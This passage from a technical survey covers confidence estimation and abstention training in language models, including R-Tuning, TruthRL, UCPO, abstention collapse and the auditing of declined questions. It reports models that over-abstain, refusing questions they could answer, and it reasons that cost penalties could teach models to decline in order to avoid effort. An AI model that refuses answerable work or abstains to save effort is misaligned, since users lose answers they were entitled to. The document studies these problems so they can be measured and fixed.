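Finlay and colleagues' own method trains one model to give both an early and a later confidence. On SimpleQA, the larger model's early confidence averaged 88%, about the same as on the other question sets, while its later confidence fell to 53% on right answers and 44% on wrong ones. The smaller model's early confidence did fall, to about 40%, so early confidence can drop on unfamiliar topics. The smaller model had trained on early confidence alone for 400 steps, compared with 100 for the larger model, which may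 explain the difference.

Ni and colleagues also found that calibration varied more between domains for predictions than for checks. The ECE of their trained prediction was 0.124 in one domain and 0.268 in another, while the ECE of the check was 0.103 and 0.104. These results suggest that new topics harm predictions more than checks, at least for trained or stated confidence. A likely reason is that a wrong or hesitant answer can reveal a gap in the model's knowledge that the question alone does not.

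### An updated model

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, the most detailed study of updates, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer each question correctly. Their pre-generation prediction was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They then trained each model on facts and measured the prediction again. Finally, they trained the updated model on the yes-or-no question itself, with labels that showed whether its answers were right.

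| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, after facts | AUROC, original | AUROC, after facts | AUROC, after judgment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
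| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Learning facts raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered AUROC in six. The 3-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability to predict its errors, while the other five declines were small (0.016 to 0.042). Judgment training then raised every model above its original AUROC and kept nearly all the gain in accuracy. The two smallest models had started near chance, so their ability to predict errors was new. In a separate experiment with two older LLaMA-2 models, AUROC stayed at 0.5 after both kinds of training, so judgment training doesn't always work.

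The models' mistakes also changed in different directions. After learning facts, the 7-billion-parameter model replied "no" to 39% of the questions it would have answered correctly, up from 20%. The largest model replied "yes" to 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%. An operator therefore can't correct for every update by moving the threshold in the same direction.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's judgment can fail to match its knowledge because the two may rely on different layers. They corrupted the model's internal representation of a question's subject and restored it one layer at a time. The yes-or-no judgment recovered most when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas earlier research had located factual recall about one-third of the way through. Training on facts mainly changed the earlier layers. These locations depend on the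 prompts and the method, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Whether checks survive an update better

The same study measured a post-generation check, the probability of the written answer, on 1,000 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had not seen in training. The table gives AUROC after two kinds of training on facts. The gentler kind replaced only the wrong answer in each of the model's own responses and trained the model on the corrected answer alone.

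| Score | Original model | Ordinary training | Gentler training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction | 0.688 | 0.519 | 0.603 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.730 | 0.541 | 0.571 |

The answer's probability degraded slightly more than the prediction after ordinary training and about twice as much after the gentler kind, so having an answer did not make the signal more robust here. This is probably because training on facts directly changes the probabilities of answers. Ordinary training also lowered accuracy on these questions from 67% to 55%, even as it raised accuracy on the questions used in training.

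This comparison covers one score of each kind and one model. No similar comparison of probes on the question with probes on the answer seems to exist. Tests and proof checkers don't depend on the model's weights, so updating the model can't directly damage them. But a less accurate model would produce more wrong drafts, and an incomplete test might pass some of them.

### Retraining the judgment after each update

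Fu and colleagues saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, while it was learning facts, and trained the judgment on all of them. Suppose a model gets a question wrong at the first two checkpoints and right at the next three. The correct judgments are then "no", "no", "yes", "yes" and "yes", so memorising one label for the question would fail. The training minimises

L = −average of log P(yₜ(q) | q, checkpoint t)

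over all questions q and checkpoints t, where yₜ(q) is "yes" if checkpoint t answers q correctly. Only the weights for the judgment change.

After the gentler training on facts, this raised AUROC on unseen questions from 0.603 to 0.770. A further stage that trained judgments and answers together raised it to 0.809. That is no better than the strongest score on the original model (0.810), so the method's advantage is in adapting to model updates. The stage-by-stage results also don't separate the benefit of using several checkpoints from the benefit of retraining at all.

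The researchers then updated the model three times with different questions. They froze one judgment after the first update and retrained another each time. "False yes" is the share of wrongly answered questions for which the judgment was above 50%.

| Update | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, retrained | False yes, frozen | False yes, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.798 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.800 | 69% | 20% |
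| 3 | 0.754 | 0.797 | 75% | 20% |

The frozen judgment still ranked questions fairly well after three updates, but its threshold had become nearly useless for catching errors. An operator unable to retrain it could probably recover much of the loss by grading some of the updated model's answers and choosing a new threshold, though the study did not test this.

Retraining a model's judgment of what it can answer may not require questions about the new facts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) taught a small model facts about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on them from 1% to 52%. The model remained poor at telling which questions about them it could answer, with a d′ of 0.20, where 0 is chance. They then trained its judgment on ordinary trivia, and d′ on the fictional facts rose to 0.65. This is still modest, since a model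 would reach it by saying it could answer 63% of the questions it gets right and 37% of those it gets wrong.

### Confidence in consistent errors

Even a retrained judgment can depend on the wrong evidence. Fu and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. The judgment should have been low for all of these, but it averaged 41% where the most common wrong answer made up less than a fifth of the samples, and 81% where it made up at least four-fifths. Only 31 questions were in the second group, and the overall correlation was weak (0.24), but the trend was steady.

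The judgment therefore misses some repeated errors, as agreement between samples does, even though it is made before the model answers. If an update firmly instills a wrong fact in a model, both signals could indicate higher confidence in that fact.

Text placed before the question also changed the judgment. On 1,460 questions, unrelated words lowered the average judgment from 60% to 18%, although accuracy rose slightly. Related sentences containing false information raised the average to 77%, while accuracy fell slightly. An operator who adds retrieved documents to the prompt therefore needs to set the threshold again with those documents in place, even if the questions and the model stay the same.

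## Training the decision to abstain into the model

A system can let the model decide when to abstain, by writing "I don't know" in place of an answer, instead of relying on a separate score and threshold. Many models do this to some extent without special training, and developers can train them to do it more.

### Abstention without special training

To find out whether models use their own confidence when they abstain, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The experiment had four phases:

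1. The model had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.
2. The model saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.
3. The researchers altered the model's activations to raise or lower its confidence.
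4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%.

In the first phase, when OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. Given a fifth option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline much better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of 77%, it was equally likely to answer and to abstain.

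GPT-4o used this confidence poorly. It declined to answer more than half the questions, but was right on only 69.1% of those it answered. On a separate set of questions, the confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, answering the same number of questions, but choosing those with the highest confidence, would have given an accuracy above 90%. A simple confidence threshold applied outside the model would probably have worked better than the model's own decisions, although the misleading warning in the prompt may have made those decisions worse.

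The third phase required access to activations, so the team used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining, and over 25 where the preference was weak. On 500 other questions, they added or subtracted the difference between the two averages from the model's activations. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without this intervention, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

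The direction clearly controls abstention, but the evidence that it works through confidence is weaker. The direction came from a contrast between preferring an answer and preferring to abstain, so it may partly represent the tendency to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the "abstain" option to the real options, but this explains little because that shift is almost the same thing as abstaining less often.

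In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers had to choose a better wording from 20 paraphrases. Stating a threshold in a prompt therefore controls abstention much less precisely than applying one to a score.

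The team also used probes to find when Gemma's confidence formed. A linear probe on the activations just before the answer explained up to 58% of the variation in confidence, while a probe at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, explained almost none. The model decides before it answers, as in pre-generation prediction, but only after reading the candidate answers. This is consistent with the probes that predict success on open questions, because confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends on how plausible the other options are.

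### Teaching by example

The best-known supervised method comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. It has three steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program compares these answers with the reference answers and separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.
3. The developers train the model to write the reference answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if it had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

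The method uses a model's errors on training questions to teach it to estimate its errors on new ones. In the original form, the model writes an answer before indicating whether it is sure, so it learns a post-generation check. A common variant, used in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), trains the model to respond to questions it got wrong with a refusal such as "I don't know". The model therefore learns to decide whether to abstain without first writing an answer.

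The way developers identify failures implicitly sets how likely a model must be to fail before it is trained to abstain. If they draw one answer to a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, they will mark the question as a failure 70% of the time. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, drew 256 answers per question for their version of R-Tuning and used "I don't know" as the target only if all of them were wrong. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, all 256 answers will be wrong with probability 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, the model learns to answer a question it almost always gets wrong.

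Training a model to abstain on one kind of question can also make it abstain too often on another. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained this way on factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% of the school math problems in GSM8K and got 2.4% right, whereas the original model got 83.0% right. Another problem is that the labels describe the model before training, and training changes what it can answer.

Changing a small share of the examples in a fine-tuning set can change how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced 2.5% of the responses in a fine-tuning set with abstentions, choosing examples that they estimated had a strong influence on abstention. All four models they tested then abstained on more unanswerable questions, and rewriting random examples had a smaller effect. Rewriting responses to encourage answering reduced abstention.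 Developers who fine-tune a model for another purpose could therefore change how often it abstains without intending to.

### TruthRL

Reinforcement learning doesn't need "I don't know" labels, because it scores the responses the model produces during training. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, so the threshold under Chow's rule is 0.5.

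TruthRL uses a common method called GRPO, which draws a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of five contains three right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention. The mean reward is 0.4, so the abstention has a negative advantage and becomes less likely. With one right answer, three wrong ones and one abstention, the mean is −0.4, and abstaining becomes more likely. Abstaining becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the threshold is again 0.5.

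Wei and colleagues trained and tested Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The table compares TruthRL with the untrained model, R-Tuning, and a version of TruthRL that scores both abstentions and wrong answers as −1.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
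| Abstention scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

TruthRL gave half as many wrong answers as the version that scored abstentions as errors, but the share of questions it answered correctly was 3.7 percentage points lower. It still answered more questions correctly than the untrained model, so training improved its answers as well as its abstention. These figures can't show how much each improvement lowered the risk.

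In principle, an operator can make the model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. A reward of r sets the ideal threshold at (1 + r)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In this experiment, the abstention rate rose with the reward, as expected, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. Each setting required a separate training run.

### Collapsing answer rates

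Other experiments found much less control. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value between 0 and 1 for expressing uncertainty. Under these rules, a model should ideally abstain when its chance of being right is below the reward for uncertainty. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, its abstention rate stayed near zero with uncertainty rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker at mathematics, ended up abstaining on almost every training problem when the reward was 0.5 or more.

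The rewards explain some of this. Before training, Llama got only 19% of the test problems right on average, so a threshold of 0.5 should make it decline most of them. But by abstaining on everything, it also gives up the problems it can solve. Zeng and colleagues explain that when right answers are rare, abstentions dominate the training signal. The model then abstains more, which makes right answers even rarer.

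Their remedy, UCPO, compares right and wrong answers only with each other and adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question. If P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses in a group, the advantage of abstaining is the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

γ = P_w / (P_u + P_w) × (1 − P_u) − P_r / (P_r + P_w) × P_u

For example, two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions give γ = 0.42, which encourages abstention. Four right answers, one wrong one and three abstentions give γ = −0.14, which discourages it. With UCPO, Llama abstained on 39% of the mathematics test problems, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 19% to 28%. However, the formula includes no penalty for a wrong answer, so an operator can't use it to choose the threshold.

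Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, offer a mathematical explanation of complete collapse. Let s be the probability that the model answers, q the probability that its answer would be right, and c the penalty for a wrong answer. The expected reward is s × [(1 + c)q − c]. The model sets s through an internal number v, with s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), and the reward pushes v by

s(1 − s) × [(1 + c)q − c]

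Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty and v₀ the original value of v, the penalty pushes v by

−β × s(1 − s) × (v − v₀)

Both expressions contain s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. The reward and the penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour therefore give it almost no push to start answering again once it has almost stopped.

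Training a model to abstain can make it stop answering questions it knows, because the same parameters control its response to every question. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and abstaining scores 0. The model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on 60% of the training questions and a 90% chance on the rest. Answering then scores an average of −2.2 on the hard questions and +0.6 on the easy ones, so the hard questions push the shared parameters towards abstaining more strongly than the easy ones push them towards answering. If each question had its own parameters, the model would learn approximately the right decision for each.

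To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions for which answering everything would lose points. They tested it on 500 other questions that it could usually get right. Its median probability of answering these fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it began again after more than 6,000 steps.

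GRPO can also change the effective penalty for a wrong answer. When answers are rare, a group of G responses contains at most one answer, and the rest are abstentions with a reward of 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. With five responses, the advantage is +2 or −2, so a penalty of 9 points, meant to set a threshold of 0.9, acts like a penalty of 1 and gives a threshold of 0.5 instead. TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so its threshold doesn't change.

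The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and after training the operator withholds low-confidence answers. The reward combines a Brier-type score for the confidence, 1 − (outcome − confidence)², with a bonus for being right. Without the bonus, a model with a 40% chance of being right would average 0.76 if it tried and reported 40%, but could score 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0%. With a bonus of 2 for a right answer, trying and reporting 40% averages 1.56, while deliberately answering wrongly still scores 1. In the experiments, a probe on the prompt supplied the confidence, so the fix relied on a prediction made before generation, with an adjustable threshold.

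These experiments restricted the model's first token to a choice between answering and refusing, and Che and colleagues did not test refusals in ordinary text. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind R-Tuning, TruthRL did not collapse completely, and its coverage ranged from 19% to 92% depending on the model and the questions. But varying the reward for abstaining between −0.5, 0 and 0.5 changed coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In a separate test on one model, raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 caused a sudden drop in coverage, and further increases had little effect.

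A stable answer rate can be reasonable. If a model can tell which questions it almost always gets right and which it almost always gets wrong, moderate thresholds will all select the same questions. That doesn't fully explain these results. When abstaining earns a reward of 0.5, answers need to be at least 75% accurate to be worth giving. Accuracy was lower than that in six of the nine combinations, so the model would have earned more on the test questions by answering none of them. The abstention rate may have responded more in Wei and colleagues' test because that test included retrieved documents and this one did not.

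### Unanswerable questions

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline questions that lack the information needed to answer them, and reported that it preserved accuracy on answerable questions. For an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also correctly explains what is missing. For an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. Even a wrong answer to an answerable question therefore scores better than declining it, so these rewards do not train the model to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong.

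| Version | Answerable, right | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| No penalty for declining answerable questions | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

Accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points compared with the model before training. Training without unanswerable questions would have raised it by 18.7 points, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about 10 points. Studies of abstention training need both comparisons, because a gain over the model before training can hide this reduction.

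### Better answers or better abstention

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the reduction in risk came from better answers and how much came from better abstention. They compared TruthRL with selective answering by the untrained model, setting the threshold so that both systems had the same coverage.

They then classified every question by what the model did before and after training. Let r₀ be the share of questions the original model got wrong, and c the coverage (not the penalty, as above). The risk is exactly

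risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it used to get wrong, so G_dis is 0.8. On the other 70, it corrects five old errors and makes one new one, so G_ans is 4/70. It now makes 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 17%. Selective answering with the same distinguishing ability would leave the 70 answers unchanged and make 16 errors, a risk of 23%.

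Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without retrieved documents. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Selective answering, token probabilities | 59.47% | 0 |
| Selective answering, P(True) | 74.84% | about 0 |
| Selective answering, semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |
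| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

Withholding answers at random would give a distinguishing ability equal to the original error rate, about 55% on average in the study. Token probabilities were therefore only slightly better than chance. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, distinguished errors from correct answers as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL still had a lower average risk, 26.9% compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy, because it gave better answers.

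The decomposition can't fully measure a trained model's judgment. It compares each abstention with the original model's answer, because the trained model gives no answer when it abstains. If training taught the model a fact but the model still declined to answer, the decomposition would count that as a good abstention.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, training for accuracy alone should provide much of it. Zhang and colleagues trained each model with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then withheld its least confident answers. They call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The table gives each method's average risk at the same coverage as the abstention-trained model in its row. The TruthRL row averages over its three abstention rewards.

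| Abstention training | Its own risk | Semantic entropy, no training | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO had a higher average risk than selective answering with a good confidence score and a model without abstention training. TAPS with a probe on the finished response had an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL and won 17 of 27 comparisons against it. TAPS with semantic entropy was practically equal to TruthRL.

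The 17 wins are weaker evidence than they appear because the 27 comparisons cover only nine combinations of model and question set, each tested with three abstention rewards that produced similar coverage. TAPS won all nine comparisons on Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built to reason at length, and its risk there was 5.05 points lower on average. On the other two models, it won 8 of 18 comparisons, and its risk was 0.30 points higher on average. A safer conclusion is that TAPS matches TruthRL overall and may beat it on reasoning models.

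Accuracy training itself had a more consistent benefit, lowering the risk of selective answering in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average. It also weakened some confidence scores, especially token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy on Llama. The probe weakened less, probably because the researchers refitted it after training. An operator who trains a model for accuracy should therefore refit the confidence score and reset its threshold.

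TAPS keeps coverage adjustable. A separate score can also lower a TruthRL model's coverage by filtering out some of its answers. On Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage. But no threshold can raise TruthRL's coverage, because the model has written no answer to the questions it declined.

All of this evidence comes from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from short factual questions. The researchers also trained a separate model for each question set, so the results don't show how either method handles a change of topic. Larger models, tasks with retrieved documents and agents that take many steps remain untested. Having the model itself decide whether to abstain could matter more in those settings, since an agent that recognises early that it can't complete a task can skip the remaining steps. TruthRL saves little computation in this comparison because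 the prompt asks the model to reason before it answers or abstains.

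## Why models may abstain too often, and why it goes unnoticed

Excessive abstention can become more common without anyone noticing. Some error statistics improve when a model abstains, and a system that declines a question without attempting it leaves no record of what it would have answered. Researchers usually worry that models abstain too little, because most tests of language models reward answering.

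### Why most tests reward guessing

Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a proof that abstaining is never the best response to such a test, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. If the score counts only correct answers, the guesser wins 64 to 60 despite giving 36 wrong answers. If the score also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the model that abstains would win 60 to 28.

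Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper lists, nine use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

Guessing also starts earlier, in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper shows that this produces errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these, but not if developers aim for high scores on tests that reward guesses.

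Adding one more test for hallucinations would do little to offset the many tests that reward guessing, so the paper proposes changing the existing ones. Each question would state a confidence target t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose

t / (1 − t)

points. This is Chow's rule in reverse, because it starts with a threshold and finds the penalty that makes it the best one. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

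The test has to state the confidence target because the best abstention rate depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often has an advantage only when the penalty is high. If every question states the target, one model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers. Such a test would also reveal over-abstention. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o often abstained when its confidence was well above the stated threshold, and each of those abstentions would have lowered its score on average.

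### How a low error rate can reward silence

A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates. The table applies four measures to the two systems from Zhang and colleagues. One system answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, and the other answers 80% with 90% accuracy.

| Measure | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
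| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 0.05% | 29% |
| Right minus wrong answers, per 100 questions | 4.9 | 64 |

Researchers call both of the middle measures the "hallucination rate". The system that leaves 95% of questions unanswered scores better on both.

Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score over all questions must assign a value to abstaining. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in overall accuracy, as a right answer in the hallucination rate, and as halfway between the two when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. Two systems' scores may therefore differ because one abstains more often, rather than because it chooses better when to abstain.

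Withholding answers at random lowers some error rates without making the remaining answers more reliable. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a designer tosses a coin to decide whether to withhold each answer. On average, 35 right and 15 wrong answers remain. Wrong answers fall from 30% to 15% of all questions, and from 100% to 23% of the questions not answered correctly (wrong or withheld). But 70% of the answers that users receive are right, the same as before.

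A similar case occurs on a public leaderboard. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is right minus wrong answers, on a scale from −100 to 100, but the firm also ranks models by hallucination rate, the third measure in the table. On the leaderboard for the first version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

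MiniCPM5-1B had few wrong answers because it left most questions unanswered. No model on the leaderboard had a right-minus-wrong score above 44. With so few errors, MiniCPM5-1B must therefore have answered at most about 45% of the questions correctly and left more than half without a full answer. A model of its size probably knew far fewer than 45% of the answers.

### Measuring over-abstention

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions and has a gate, which is a pre-generation prediction with a threshold. The gate declines 200 questions, and the model answers the other 800, getting 720 right. The operator sees a coverage of 80% and a risk of 10%. Suppose also that the model would have answered 60 of the declined questions correctly. This gives two measures of over-abstention:

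- Of the 200 declined questions, the model would have answered 30% correctly.
- Of the 780 questions the model could answer correctly, the gate declined 7.7%.

The operator can't calculate either figure from coverage and risk, which would be the same whether the model could have answered all 200 questions correctly or none.

A gate that loses 60 right answers isn't necessarily too strict. With a penalty of c = 1, answering all 200 declined questions would gain 60 points and lose 140, so declining them all is better than answering them all. But suppose 100 of the questions each have a 55% chance of a right answer and the other 100 have a 5% chance. Answering the first hundred would gain 10 points on average. A gate that declines them either has too high a threshold or doesn't separate the two groups.

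### Why false predictions of failure persist

If a gate wrongly predicts success, the model gives a wrong answer, which a user may report or an operator may mark. A wrong prediction of failure leaves no answer to mark, so an operator who adjusts the gate using only reported errors will keep making it stricter.

In their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues study this kind of missing feedback in judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Released defendants may also differ from detained ones in ways that no dataset records, such as how they behaved in court, so an analyst can't assume that a detained defendant would have acted like a released one with the same recorded history.

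A gate's decisions are easier to analyse in one respect, because the system can store the score behind each one. But a gate with a fixed threshold answers no questions that score below it, so the operator has no graded answers in that range and can only extrapolate from higher-scoring questions.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If courts assign cases at random, the people lenient judges release provide evidence about defendants stricter judges would have detained. An operator could similarly send a random share of questions to a version of the system with a lower threshold for answering. Unlike a court, an operator can also have the model answer a declined question privately, so that nobody acts on the answer.

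*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) covers learning under the same restriction. A learner accepts or rejects each item in a series and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts it, just as one has to taste an apple to know whether it is good. Accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one are both mistakes, but the learner only finds out about the first kind. Because it learns nothing from the items it rejects, it sometimes has to accept a doubtful one to find out whether it is good.

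Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly on 100 topics and 30% on another 100. The operator marks five answers on each topic and lets the model answer only on topics where at least three were right. By chance, this blocks about 16 of the good topics and allows about 16 of the bad ones. As the model answers more questions on the 16 bad topics, its errors accumulate and the operator blocks those topics too. The 16 good topics stay blocked because the model produces no new answers on them, so only the over-abstention lasts.

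An update that teaches a model new facts can also make it abstain too often. In Fu and colleagues' study, one model wrongly predicted failure more often after such an update. If a system abstained whenever the model predicted failure, its users would see only the refusals and could not tell that the model now knew more.

Post-generation checks also reject correct answers, but the system can save the rejected drafts. An operator can later grade a draft, compare it with a source created after the user asked, or use it to test a better check. Saving drafts helps only if someone grades them, because users don't see the rejected answers and so can't report that a good one was withheld.

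Much of this advantage comes from record-keeping. An operator who saves the declined questions can have the model answer them later. This works well for trivia but less well for agent tasks, because the website or program involved may have changed by then.

### Auditing the declined questions

In the example with 1,000 questions, the operator could have the model answer a random 20 of the 200 declined ones privately and mark the results. On average, 6 of the 20 would be right, which gives the correct estimate of 30%. For n answers drawn from N declined questions, the standard error is

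√(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

With p = 0.3, n = 20 and N = 200, the standard error is 0.102 × 0.951 = 0.097, or about 10 percentage points. An operator who found 6 right answers among the 20 could conclude that the true share is probably between 10% and 50%, or 20 to 100 questions. This estimate is rough but much better than none, and it adds only 20 answers, or 2.5%, to the 800 the system already gives. Marking 60 answers instead of 20 would reduce the standard error to about 5 points.

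The estimate becomes useful when the operator compares it with the threshold. With a penalty of c = 1, a group of questions is worth answering only if more than 50% of the answers would be right, so an estimate of 30% gives no reason to let the model answer the whole group. If a wrong answer loses only a quarter of a point, the threshold is 20%, and the audit doesn't settle whether the model should answer the whole group.

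It helps to divide the sample by the gate's score. If the gate gave its higher scores to the 100 questions with a 55% chance, ten answers from the upper half and ten from the lower half would contain about 5.5 and 0.5 right answers on average. That gap would suggest that the halves differ, but ten answers are too few to show that accuracy in the upper half is above 50%, because the standard error is about 16 percentage points. An operator who wants to adjust the threshold precisely should therefore mark more of the questions just below it.

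### Whether models learn to avoid effort

Declining a question without attempting it saves almost all the computation of answering it. Developers who penalise long or computationally intensive responses during training could therefore teach a model to decline too early. This claim rests on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments.

Suppose that producing an answer costs k points and declining immediately costs nothing. Answering then has an expected score of (1 + c)p − c − k, and the threshold rises to

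p ≥ (c + k) / (1 + c)

With c = 1 and k = 0.2, the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the model should decline questions it has a 55% chance of answering correctly. If it writes the answer before deciding whether to release it, it has already lost the 0.2 points, and the threshold for release stays at 0.5. The penalty for writing an answer therefore favours early abstention in particular.

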